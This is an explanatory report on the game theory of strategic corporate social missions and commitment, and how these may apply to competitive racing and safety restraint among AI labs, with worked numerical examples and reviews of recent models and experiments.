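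The leader needs the rival to have a mission only because the firms choose their technologies simultaneously. If a rival that cared only about profit had to choose first and couldn't switch back, it would expect a firm with a mission to match its choice, so it would pick the clean technology and earn 6 instead of 4.

Albuquerque and Cabral believe that their results extend to industries with many firms, where the leader might be a group of firms. Their example is palm oil, where Unilever and other large companies in the Consumer Goods Forum pushed for sustainable production. The analogy is imperfect because those companies bought the palm oil and could pressure suppliers directly, while competitors usually have less power over one another.

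Some evidence suggests that firms copy their rivals' social policies. A study by Cao, Liang and Zhan found that when shareholders narrowly passed a social responsibility proposal at one company, its competitors then tended to adopt similar policies. Close votes are useful evidence because chance plays a large part in their outcome. The finding fits the model, but competitors might also copy a policy to please their own investors or customers, whether or not the firms gain from acting together.

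### Shared reputations and supply chains

The same three equilibria appear when firms share a reputation. In Albuquerque and Cabral's second example, customers can't tell which firms treat workers well and judge the whole industry by its worst employer, so demand depends on the lowest wage any firm pays. Suppose customers would pay at most 1 for the product and each firm chooses a wage cost of 0.2 or 0.3 per unit. In convenient units, each firm earns 128 if both pay the low wage and 147 if both pay the high one. If they choose differently, the low-wage firm earns 162 and the high-wage firm earns 72.

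Paying the high wage thus costs a firm 15 if its rival also pays it and 56 if its rival doesn't. A mission works if it makes paying the high wage worth between 15 and 56 to the firm. This range is proportionally much wider than the range from 3 to 4 in the technology example, because one firm's high wage does so little for the industry's reputation unless the other firm pays it too.

The supply-chain example does not require a leader. Two firms make successive parts of the same product, so neither earns anything unless both are operating. Each can invest in resilience, for instance by buying a generator. A firm that spends *x*²/2 on resilience has probability *x* of staying in operation when a disruption hits it.

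Suppose the chance of a disruption is 50%, half of disruptions hit both firms and the rest hit only one, and production is worth 2 to each firm. Without missions, each firm chooses a resilience *x* of 0.5 and earns 1.25. If one owner adopts a mission that adds 0.1 per unit of resilience to the firm's objective, that firm raises its *x* to about 0.63, and its partner responds by raising its own to about 0.57. Profits rise to about 1.28 for the firm with the mission and 1.32 for its partner. If both firms have missions, each chooses 0.7 and earns 1.35.

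A mission is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning each owner does better with one whatever the other does. The firm with the mission can act immediately, because its partner gains from its investment and does not compete with it for customers. Albuquerque and Cabral show that this holds in general if the mission weight is small enough.

### A narrow band

In the technology example, a mission weight below 3 has no effect, because even a firm whose rival had adopted would hold out for the 9. Albuquerque and Cabral remark that without the upper limit of 4 on the weight, the equilibrium in which both missions fail would disappear. They are right, but the good equilibrium would disappear too.

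Suppose the weight is 5. A firm with a mission now adopts the clean technology even if its rival doesn't. The rival's owner would therefore go without a mission and earn 9, while the first firm would earn nothing. Each owner would rather be the one without a mission, so in the only equilibrium neither firm has one and both earn 4. A profit-seeking owner can use a mission to lead only if the firm would not adopt the clean technology unless its rival did too.

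The width of the band depends on how much the firms gain by acting together. If the clean technology gave each firm a profit of 8, any weight between 1 and 4 would work. If it gave them 5 or less, no weight would work. In this example, joint adoption has to raise profits by more than a quarter for missions to help.

Letting owners choose only between zero and θ also ignores how hard it is to set a weight within the band. Owners would have to know their rivals' costs well enough to choose the right weight, and then write it into a charter or a pay contract. Albuquerque and Cabral cite research by Bebchuk and Tallarita showing that over half of the largest American companies tie some executive pay to environmental or social measures, but that the share of pay tied to them at those companies ranges from about 1% to 12.5%. In the technology example, the mission must account for at least a third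 of the value a firm sees in joint adoption. The two percentages measure different things, but the pay incentives look weak by comparison.

### The charge of cheap talk

In the technology example, an owner who could quietly drop the mission after the rival had committed to the clean technology would earn 9 instead of 6.

In comments on the paper *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, published under the same title, Žaldokas doubts that real mission statements are credible commitments. They are often vague (for example, "to accelerate the world's transition to sustainable energy"), and firms can abandon them. Rivals may get only a noisy impression of what a firm will do. Žaldokas suggests that published pay contracts for chief executives might be more credible, and also asks why firms wouldn't just meet and agree on a standard. One reason is that competition authorities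 may treat the agreement as collusion.

In 2022, Albuquerque and Cabral answered the objection that mission statements are cheap talk mainly by pointing to how prominent the statements had become. They also thought events such as the Business Roundtable's 2019 declaration, in which chief executives of large American companies endorsed a broader corporate purpose, made it easier to hold firms to their word. By 2023 they were citing evidence that the declaration had had little effect. They revised their defence to distinguish a joint statement, which tends to be vague, from one company's specific promise, which puts that company's own reputation at risk. They add that firms can strengthen a mission by appointing sympathetic directors, attracting investors who share it or changing their legal form.

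Their main example of a specific promise was General Motors' January 2021 announcement that it would phase out petroleum-powered cars and trucks by 2035. They expected GM's reputation to suffer significantly if it failed. *GM slow-rolls its all-EV aspirations* (Ferris, 2025) reported that GM was putting $4 billion into mostly gasoline-powered vehicles, which made the goal all but impossible to reach. Yet in October 2026 GM's shares were trading near their all-time high (Shontell, 2026, *GM's Mary Barra says the EV transition is still the destination*). Barra, GM's chief executive, said she didn't think the mission had shifted.

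This result counts against the reputation argument, but it isn't a clean test. The Trump administration had removed rules and incentives that favoured electric vehicles, so investors could easily excuse the change. GM had also put money behind its original promise. CBT News reported that the company had booked $10.9 billion in charges related to electric vehicles since mid-2025. The model implies that a firm with a sincere mission will keep the old technology if its rivals do, and outsiders can't easily tell such a firm from one that was never sincere.

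Albuquerque and Cabral's other example was Allbirds, a shoe company that went public in 2021 while advertising its commitment to sustainability. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Its charter named environmental conservation as that benefit, according to eWeek's *Allbirds Exits Footwear, Pivots to AI Cloud Business as 'NewBird AI'*.

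In April 2026 Allbirds, once worth $4 billion, agreed to sell its brand for $39 million and announced that it would rent out computer hardware for AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Allbirds ditches sneaker business to pivot to AI compute*, reported that the company's shares rose by more than 700%. Allbirds also asked shareholders to remove the environmental purpose from its charter (Fortune, 2026), and by June it had given up its public benefit status, according to Stocktwits' *BIRD Stock To Finally Take Flight?*.

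Allbirds' shoe business had already failed, so the company did not drop its mission in order to exploit a rival that had followed its lead. The share price presumably rose because of the AI plan. Still, the case weakens one of Albuquerque and Cabral's proposals, that shareholders should vote on mission statements to give them more legal force, because shareholders could also vote to remove them.

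### Sincere and strategic owners

An owner who cares about clean energy will want the firm to have a clean-energy mission. So will an owner who cares only about money and expects the rival to follow. Albuquerque and Cabral conclude that no one can tell from an owner's behaviour which of the two they are. They mention an activist investor who won three seats on Exxon's board in 2021 to reduce the company's carbon footprint. Observers might dispute whether the investor cared about the climate or was making a strategic move, but in the model Exxon's competitors would respond the same way in either case.

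This holds only under the model's conditions. If a sincere owner's weight is above 4, the firm adopts the clean technology alone and loses its market, which no profit-seeking owner would choose.

The two owners would also behave differently if they could drop the mission. Once the rival had adopted the clean technology, the strategic owner would go back to the old one and earn 9. A sincere owner with a weight of 3.6 would keep the clean technology, because joint adoption is worth 9.6 to them. So the founders' motives matter to competitors mainly when the firm can easily drop its mission.

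### How far AI labs resemble the model

Albuquerque and Cabral do not discuss AI, but parts of their argument might apply to AI labs, probably most closely where labs share a reputation. If the public and regulators judge AI companies by the worst of them, one lab's spending on safety does little for the industry's standing while another lab is careless, as in the wage example. Albuquerque and Cabral suggest that the threat of regulation can have a similar effect when a government will refrain from regulating only if every firm improves. The argument applies less well if customers can tell the labs apart, because a lab could then earn a reputation for safety on its own, and its competitors would lose less by not following its example.

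Shared research may not fit the clean technology example as well. Safety tests and monitoring tools may become cheaper and better as more labs use them, as batteries do. But in that example only firms that adopt the clean technology get the lower cost, whereas a lab can often read a competitor's published research without adopting a mission or changing how it trains its models. And if a safety technique also makes a product more useful, labs will adopt it for profit anyway.

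A common disaster gives every lab a stake in the others' caution, as in the supply-chain example, but that stake is not enough to make one lab's caution encourage another's. Suppose each of two labs has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin both. If one lab halves its risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by 0.98 of a percentage point. If the other lab had already halved its risk, the same step would add 0.99 of a point. The other lab's caution benefits the first lab greatly but gives it almost no extra reason to be careful. The effect becomes large only when the other lab is very dangerous. If the other lab's risk were 50%, the first lab would add only half a point by halving its risk.

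Unlike the two firms in the supply chain, labs also compete with one another, so a cautious lab may lose customers to a faster one. There are more than two labs, and any of them could gain by refusing to join. Competitors can also see whether a carmaker is building electric cars more easily than how much care a lab takes before a release.

A lab that behaved like the leader in the technology example would declare its concern for safety, then wait for its rivals to declare theirs before making any serious sacrifice. A lab that made the sacrifice first, hoping its rivals would copy it, would need some further reason to expect that they would. Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top" in safety depends on rivals copying a lab that goes first in this way.

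The size of the reward for holding out also matters. In the technology example, a firm that holds out while its rival adopts earns 9. If it earned 12, a mission would need a weight above 6 to stop a firm from holding out but below 4 to stop it from acting alone, so no weight could do both. AI companies might be in that position if the first lab to build a much more capable system could take most of the market.

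## Whether a safety objective makes rival AI labs slow down or speed up

A lab's restraint slows its rivals if it reduces what they gain by hurrying, and speeds them up if it increases that gain. In the example below, which is original to this report and uses invented numbers, the same safety mission slows one kind of rival and speeds up another.

### One mission, two responses

Two labs each choose how fast to develop AI. A lab that chooses speed *x* while its rival chooses *y* gets a payoff of

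160 + 10*x* − *x*²/2 + *kxy* − 16*y*.

Speed brings a lab revenue at a rising cost. A rival's speed harms the lab by taking customers and adding to a danger that both labs share. *k* measures how the rival's speed changes the value of going faster. Speeds are strategic complements when *k* is positive, because a faster rival gives the lab more reason to speed up, and strategic substitutes when *k* is negative, because a faster rival gives it less.

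One lab now adopts a mission that subtracts 3*x* from what its management maximises. The rival sees the mission and believes it. The payoffs below leave out the subtraction, so they show how the lab's owners would fare if they didn't share the mission.

| | Neither lab has a mission | One lab has a mission |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (*k* = 0.5) | Both choose 20 and get 40 | Lab chooses 16 and gets 48; rival chooses 18 and gets 66 |
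| Substitutes (*k* = −0.5) | Both choose 6.7 and get 75.6 | Lab chooses 2.7 and gets 32.9; rival chooses 8.7 and gets 154.9 |

When the labs' choices are strategic complements, the lab's owners gain only because the rival slows down. If the rival had ignored the mission and stayed at 20, the lab would have chosen 17 and its payoff would have fallen to 35.5.

With substitutes, the owners lose more than half their payoff. The labs' combined speed still falls, from 13.3 to 11.3, but the faster lab's speed rises from 6.7 to 8.7. The mission therefore increases the danger if that danger comes mainly from the most advanced system.

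### The sign rule

Suppose the mission subtracts *m* for each unit of speed. Management then does best by choosing *x* = 10 − *m* + *ky*, while the rival chooses *y* = 10 + *kx*. If the lab slows by one unit, the rival slows by *k* units, which means that it speeds up when *k* is negative. Solving the two equations gives

*x* = 10/(1 − *k*) − *m*/(1 − *k*²) and *y* = 10/(1 − *k*) − *km*/(1 − *k*²).

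A lab near its most profitable speed loses almost nothing by slowing slightly, so a little restraint affects its owners almost entirely through the rival's response. Their payoff initially changes at a rate of *k*(16 − *kx*)/(1 − *k*²) per unit of *m*. The term 16 − *kx* is the harm that an extra unit of the rival's speed does to the lab. It is positive in both examples, so the rate has the same sign as *k*. A little restraint therefore benefits the owners if the rival also slows down and hurts them if the rival speeds up. The rule would reverse if a rival's speed helped the lab on balance, perhaps because the rival published everything it learned.

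Too much restraint can also reduce the owners' payoff. When *k* is 0.5, the payoff is 40 + 4*m* − 4*m*²/9. It peaks at 49 when *m* is 4.5 and drops below 40, its value when *m* is 0, once *m* exceeds 9.

The sign of *k* for real AI labs isn't obvious. A lab that fears losing its place can slow down a little when its rival does, which makes speeds complements. But a lab that had given up on first place might speed up if a slower rival put it within reach. The effect of the shared danger is also ambiguous. A rival's caution gives a lab a little more reason to be careful, as in the earlier catastrophe example. But if the danger rises ever more steeply with the labs' combined speed, one lab's slowdown makes it safer for another to speed up.

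### Racing to the precipice

In an early formal model of the AI race, teams' safety choices tend to be strategic complements. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

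Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If the enmity between two teams fell to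 0.5, both would choose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others until none has reason to reduce them further. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also says that a firm that cuts safety to improve its chances of winning encourages its competitors to do the same.

The same logic can also lead a rival to take more care. The original paper gives every team the same enmity, but its assumptions can also be used to calculate what happens when only one team's enmity changes. A mission to benefit humanity might lower a lab's enmity, since a lab that wants a good outcome should mind less about who achieves it. Suppose one of two teams hands control to managers with an enmity of 0.5, and the other team, whose enmity is still 1, knows this. The first team raises its safety from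 0.5 to about 0.78, and its rival responds by raising its own from 0.5 to about 0.68. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 28%.

The first team's owners gain even if they still care only about winning. Their chance of finishing first drops from 50% to about 40%, but their expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.31 because a win is now much more likely to be safe. The rival becomes more careful because it is now more likely to win, so its precautions are more likely to matter. If the rival had stayed at 0.5, the owners would have got only 0.23.

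Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful. With two teams and the values above, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds if teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. A leading team that discovers another is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

But these teams choose their level of safety only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down. Safety research also makes no progress while they wait.

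### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (September 2026) add both features in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, disaster arrives at a rate called the hazard, which may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

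Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit if they advance together.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other keep to the safety threshold, and if they are somewhat above it, they pause until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, but the leader may choose not to wait. When safety is too far behind, firms would lose too much by pausing, so even those that follow the pacing profile keep racing.

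Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard to determine which pattern can last. It is the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the true hazard. There are three regions.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and firms that start level at the threshold cannot pace forever. The extra growth from racing together outweighs the danger.
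- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and in the interior of the region both firms would prefer pacing.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm that was ahead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The table below applies the paper's payoff formulas to these values, with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that stays constant above the threshold. The firms start level at the threshold. Each cell shows whether pacing forever or racing forever is better, with the payoff from that choice followed by the payoff from the other.

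| Hazard | Rival always paces | Rival paces until it sees the firm race | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Race: 0.53, not 0.40 | Race: 0.42, not 0.40 | Race: 0.42, not 0.29 |
| 0.9 | Race: 0.42, not 0.40 | Pace: 0.40, not 0.34 | Race: 0.34, not 0.26 |
| 1.2 | Pace: 0.40, not 0.37 | Pace: 0.40, not 0.31 | Race: 0.31, not 0.24 |

The middle row matters most for a safety mission. At this hazard, a lab that promises to pace whatever happens gives its rival a reason to race ahead, because the rival knows the lab won't race in response. If the lab promises to pace only while its rival does, the rival's best response is to pace as well. The rival matches unconditional restraint only at the highest hazard, where it paces out of fear for its own profits.

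Whether a firm slows down also depends on what it expects its rival to do later, much as in the coordination game between firms with missions. Using the same values and a hazard that rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm at the safety threshold with a small lead. Racing at once gives the firm a payoff of 0.3448. Slowing down gives it 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing even after drawing level, but about 0.37 if the rival starts pacing after catching up.

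Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. A lab's published safety research could therefore help slow its rivals, even though safer technology might be expected to encourage speed. If the research makes the threshold rise faster, then in the model a firm gives up less growth by keeping to it.

### Hidden capabilities and mistrust

AI companies usually develop models internally for some time before releasing them. In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh let a firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lead before the rival reacts. In the middle region, if the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, firms can sustain pacing only when the lag is short enough.

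How short the lag must be depends heavily on the hazard. If racing together doubled each firm's profits every year and the other values in the table stayed the same, pacing could survive a lag of about ten and a half months with a hazard of 0.9, but only six or seven weeks with a hazard of 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms might gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

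This conclusion seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger, but the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is and can't respond to one another's precautions. In the later model, they learn whether a rival has kept to a safe pace and can respond if it hasn't.

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a race in which firms cannot restart once they stop and only further development creates danger. When the risk is high relative to the profit from advancing, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described a similar preference at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he replied, "I think so."

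Such firms may still race to disaster if each suspects that the other would never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium in this model ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A credible safety mission could help by persuading a rival that the lab would stop.

Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops first. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which firms stop early, although speeding up detection even further eventually restores it.

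### When only one lab counts the wider losses

The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted social losses. They don't consider the case where only one firm counted them, but their results give a good idea of what would happen.

Suppose one lab's mission leads it to treat a disaster as a quarter worse than the loss of its own future profits. It then behaves as if the hazard were a quarter higher, so if the true hazard is 0.4, it acts as if it were 0.5 and is willing to pace alongside its rival. But the rival still acts on a hazard of 0.4. Its payoff from racing is 0.42, whatever the first lab does, and its payoff if both pace is only 0.40. One lab's mission therefore can't produce lasting mutual restraint in this region. It doesn't reduce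 the danger either, because the rival alone advances the frontier as fast as if both labs had raced.

The mission could have a larger effect if the true hazard were 0.9. The rival would then be willing to pace if it expected the lab to pace in return, and the mission leads the lab to act as if the hazard were about 1.13, which is above the upper boundary. The lab would slow down whenever it was ahead, so endless racing by both firms would no longer be an equilibrium. This doesn't determine what the rival would do after catching up. A lab that is level or behind still can't make the world safer by slowing down alone, which gives safety-minded founders an argument for staying at the frontier.

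One lab's mission probably has less effect when there are more than two labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Under its illustrative assumptions, racing labs would take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule, chosen for the labs' joint benefit, would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to about 4%.

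If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the other two slow down only part of the way toward it. The labs' choices are weak complements in this case, but Gan warns that the response depends on how the prize works, and one lab's restraint may not lead the others to slow down.

Gan also separates two reasons for racing: each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to win the commercial prize. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which these reasons can be removed from the model. This share is 44% if the assumed risk at full speed is 25%. A mission that makes one lab take the danger more seriously does not weaken its rivals' desire for the prize.

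Gan finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, beyond a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to lose from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI). They conclude that commitment devices can help in some environments.

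### Benevolent preemption

A lab that cares about safety may speed up because its leaders believe they are more careful than their competitors and that the world will be safer if they develop advanced AI first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this "benevolent preemption".

In Tan's model, one of two players deploys AGI first. Deployment costs *I* and succeeds with probability π. Success yields a prize *V*, while failure is a catastrophe that costs both players *D*. If the leader takes the whole prize, leading is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* and following is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from a catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it doesn't affect the choice. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

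If a player thinks its own deployment would succeed with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂, the advantage of leading becomes π₁*V* − *I* + *D*(π₁ − π₂). Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It makes a player that fears a worse catastrophe willing to deploy for a smaller prize. If *I* is 10 and both players have an 80% chance of success, a player will deploy for any prize above 12.5. If it thinks its rival has only a 70% chance, that threshold falls to 6.25 when the loss from a catastrophe is 50, and to 2.5 when the loss is 80.

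This result depends on the player comparing only leading with following, and not considering a future in which both wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model both firms can wait, and a greater danger makes them more likely to do so. Tan acknowledges that cooperation is stable in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He argues that their result applies before a race begins, whereas his model describes one already under way. A lab's leaders could reasonably hold either view, depending on whether they think their competitors can still be persuaded to wait.

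Tan names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as leaders who have justified taking part in the race with the belief that they are safer than their rivals. The examples differ somewhat, since Tan describes Amodei as seeking influence over the industry's standards, which requires a strong position but not necessarily deploying first.

In the opening example, benevolent preemption amounts to adding 3*x* to management's objective instead of subtracting it. With complements, the lab speeds up from 20 to 24, the rival speeds up from 20 to 22, and the lab's own payoff falls from 40 to 24. With substitutes, the lab speeds up from 6.7 to 10.7, the rival slows to 4.7, and the lab's payoff rises from 75.6 to 110.2. Preemption therefore raises the lab's payoff with substitutes, where restraint does not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents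 more likely to race too, which is the complements case.

A rival can't tell from a lab's stated aim of benefiting humanity whether the lab will go slower or faster. Suppose speeds are complements and the lab intends restraint, but its rival expects preemption. The rival chooses a speed of 22, the lab responds with 18, and the lab's payoff is 24 instead of the 40 it would have had without a mission.

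### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a rival in a simplified race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

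The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Two players who always chose Safe would earn an average of 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. In the two riskier versions, players would therefore earn far more if both always chose Safe.

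Participants nonetheless chose Unsafe often, at average rates of 64%, 56% and 56% after the first round, in order of increasing risk. A comparison of the 60% and 90% versions, planned in advance, showed no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

In exploratory analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe in the previous round as after the rival chose Safe. This suggests that players matched their rivals' choices, in which case restraint by one would encourage restraint by the other, but some pairs may simply have contained two reckless people. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the estimated effect on players who had just chosen Safe was weaker and fell slightly short of statistical significance.

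The evidence about falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not show that one round's choice caused the next.

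In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded quite differently to their rivals. A model could also recall the rules well but track the race poorly, so these results are weak evidence about how people or companies would behave.

Unlike labs in an AI race, the players in the experiment shared no risk of disaster, because a setback could ruin only the player who suffered it. A rival's caution still helped a player, but only by raising the payoff in each round and making the prize easier to win. Participants also faced rivals who could retaliate, and none faced a rival bound to choose Safe, as a lab with an unconditional mission would be. Against such a rival, matching its choices would earn 59 points on average. Choosing Unsafe just once would be enough to win the race,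 and would earn about 102 points when the maximum risk was 60% and about 97 when it was 90%.

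## Whether a chosen objective can be seen and cannot be undone

The results so far assume that rivals know a firm's objective before they act, and that nobody changes it after they respond. Economists have worked out how much of the strategic advantage remains when either assumption fails.

### Secret contracts

In the output example, an owner who gives a manager a bonus of 15 per unit earns 450, because the rival cuts its output to 15 units. Suppose the rival can't see the contract but believes the bonus is 15. The owner could then pay the manager on profit alone, and the manager would make 22.5 units against the rival's 15, earning the firm about 506. Whatever the rival expects, the owner does best to offer no bonus, because a secret one distorts the manager's output without affecting the rival's. The rival therefore has no reason to believe in the bonus, and both firms make 20 units and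 earn 400, as if neither owner could delegate.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) showed that this holds much more generally. If contracts are secret, agents reach the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the people who hired them would have reached by playing themselves. The proof requires everyone to know that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent, and that the two sides have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions typically fail. For instance, a firm might have to reward sales because it can't measure effort, and rivals who know the industry could guess this without reading the contract. A term the firm adopted for internal reasons would then also commit the manager. By the same reasoning, a lab that needs a safety mission to recruit researchers might persuade rivals that the mission affects its decisions, even if they can't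 see how.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe other situations in which secret delegation is beneficial. The benefit depends on whether the agent receives incentives or instructions, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely the rival is to find out. To see how much the chance of discovery matters in the output example, suppose the rival learns the size of the bonus with probability *p*, and the manager knows whether it has. The owner's best bonus is 120*p*/(9 − *p*), which is 15 if the rival always finds out and zero if it never does. With an even chance of discovery, the best bonus is about 7.1 and the owner earns about 436, capturing more than 70% of the possible gain. With a 10% chance, the owner earns about 409. This fits Matthew Bloomfield's finding that disclosure rules affected where firms used revenue-based pay.

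### Seeing the agent but not the contract

Rivals often know that a firm has appointed someone, but not on what terms. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, illustrate this with a bargaining game. A proposer offers to divide $6, either keeping $5 and giving the responder $1 or keeping $1 and giving her $5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder playing for herself would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

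She can instead hire an agent for less than $4 in total. A tough contract rewards the agent for rejecting $1 and accepting $5, while a weak one rewards the agent for accepting anything. The proposer knows she has hired an agent but can't see the contract. If he thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least 80%, he does better by offering $5.

This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume that any agent had a weak contract. In the other, she hires an agent and gets the $5 offer. Koçkesen and Ok find the first kind implausible, since the responder wouldn't pay an agent to accept $1 when she could accept it herself for free. The proposer should therefore infer that any agent he meets is tough.

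A rival might reason the same way about a lab whose founders have given up some control to protect its mission. The inference is weaker if the founders had other reasons for giving up control, such as attracting staff or investors. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the responder can't change the contract once bargaining has begun.

### When rivals see almost everything

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argued that a first mover loses its advantage if the follower observes its choice with even slight error. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader would like to commit to S, but both play C if they choose at the same time.

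| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader. The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so if they choose at the same time, both play C and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

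Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. If she is certain that the leader plays S, she will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader could switch to C and get 6, so the leader can't play S for certain in equilibrium. The only pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither player randomises, is for both to play C. The leader loses the whole benefit of moving first, even if the reports are right 99.99% of the time.

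Even a small chance of discovery helped the owner with the secret bonus, because a rival that discovered the bonus could be sure it existed. The follower in Bagwell's model can't tell a true report from a false one, so she relies on what she already believed.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. Suppose the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A report of C is equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is indifferent between her two moves. If she always plays S after a report of S, and about 49% of the time after a report of C, the leader is also indifferent between his. Neither can gain by changing strategy, and the leader gets about 4.99, almost the full value of commitment.

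In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. These equilibria alone therefore don't determine whether commitment keeps nearly all of its value or almost none. Van Damme and Hurkens built a theory from existing ideas about how players settle on one equilibrium, and it selects the one with high commitment.

Turocy calculates that this equilibrium exists only if reports are at least 75% accurate. Playing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1 but raises it by 2 whenever it changes the follower's move from C to S, so it must raise the chance that the follower plays S by at least 50 percentage points. If the follower believes every report and reports are 75% accurate, she plays S 75% of the time when the leader plays S and 25% of the time when the leader plays C, which is just enough.

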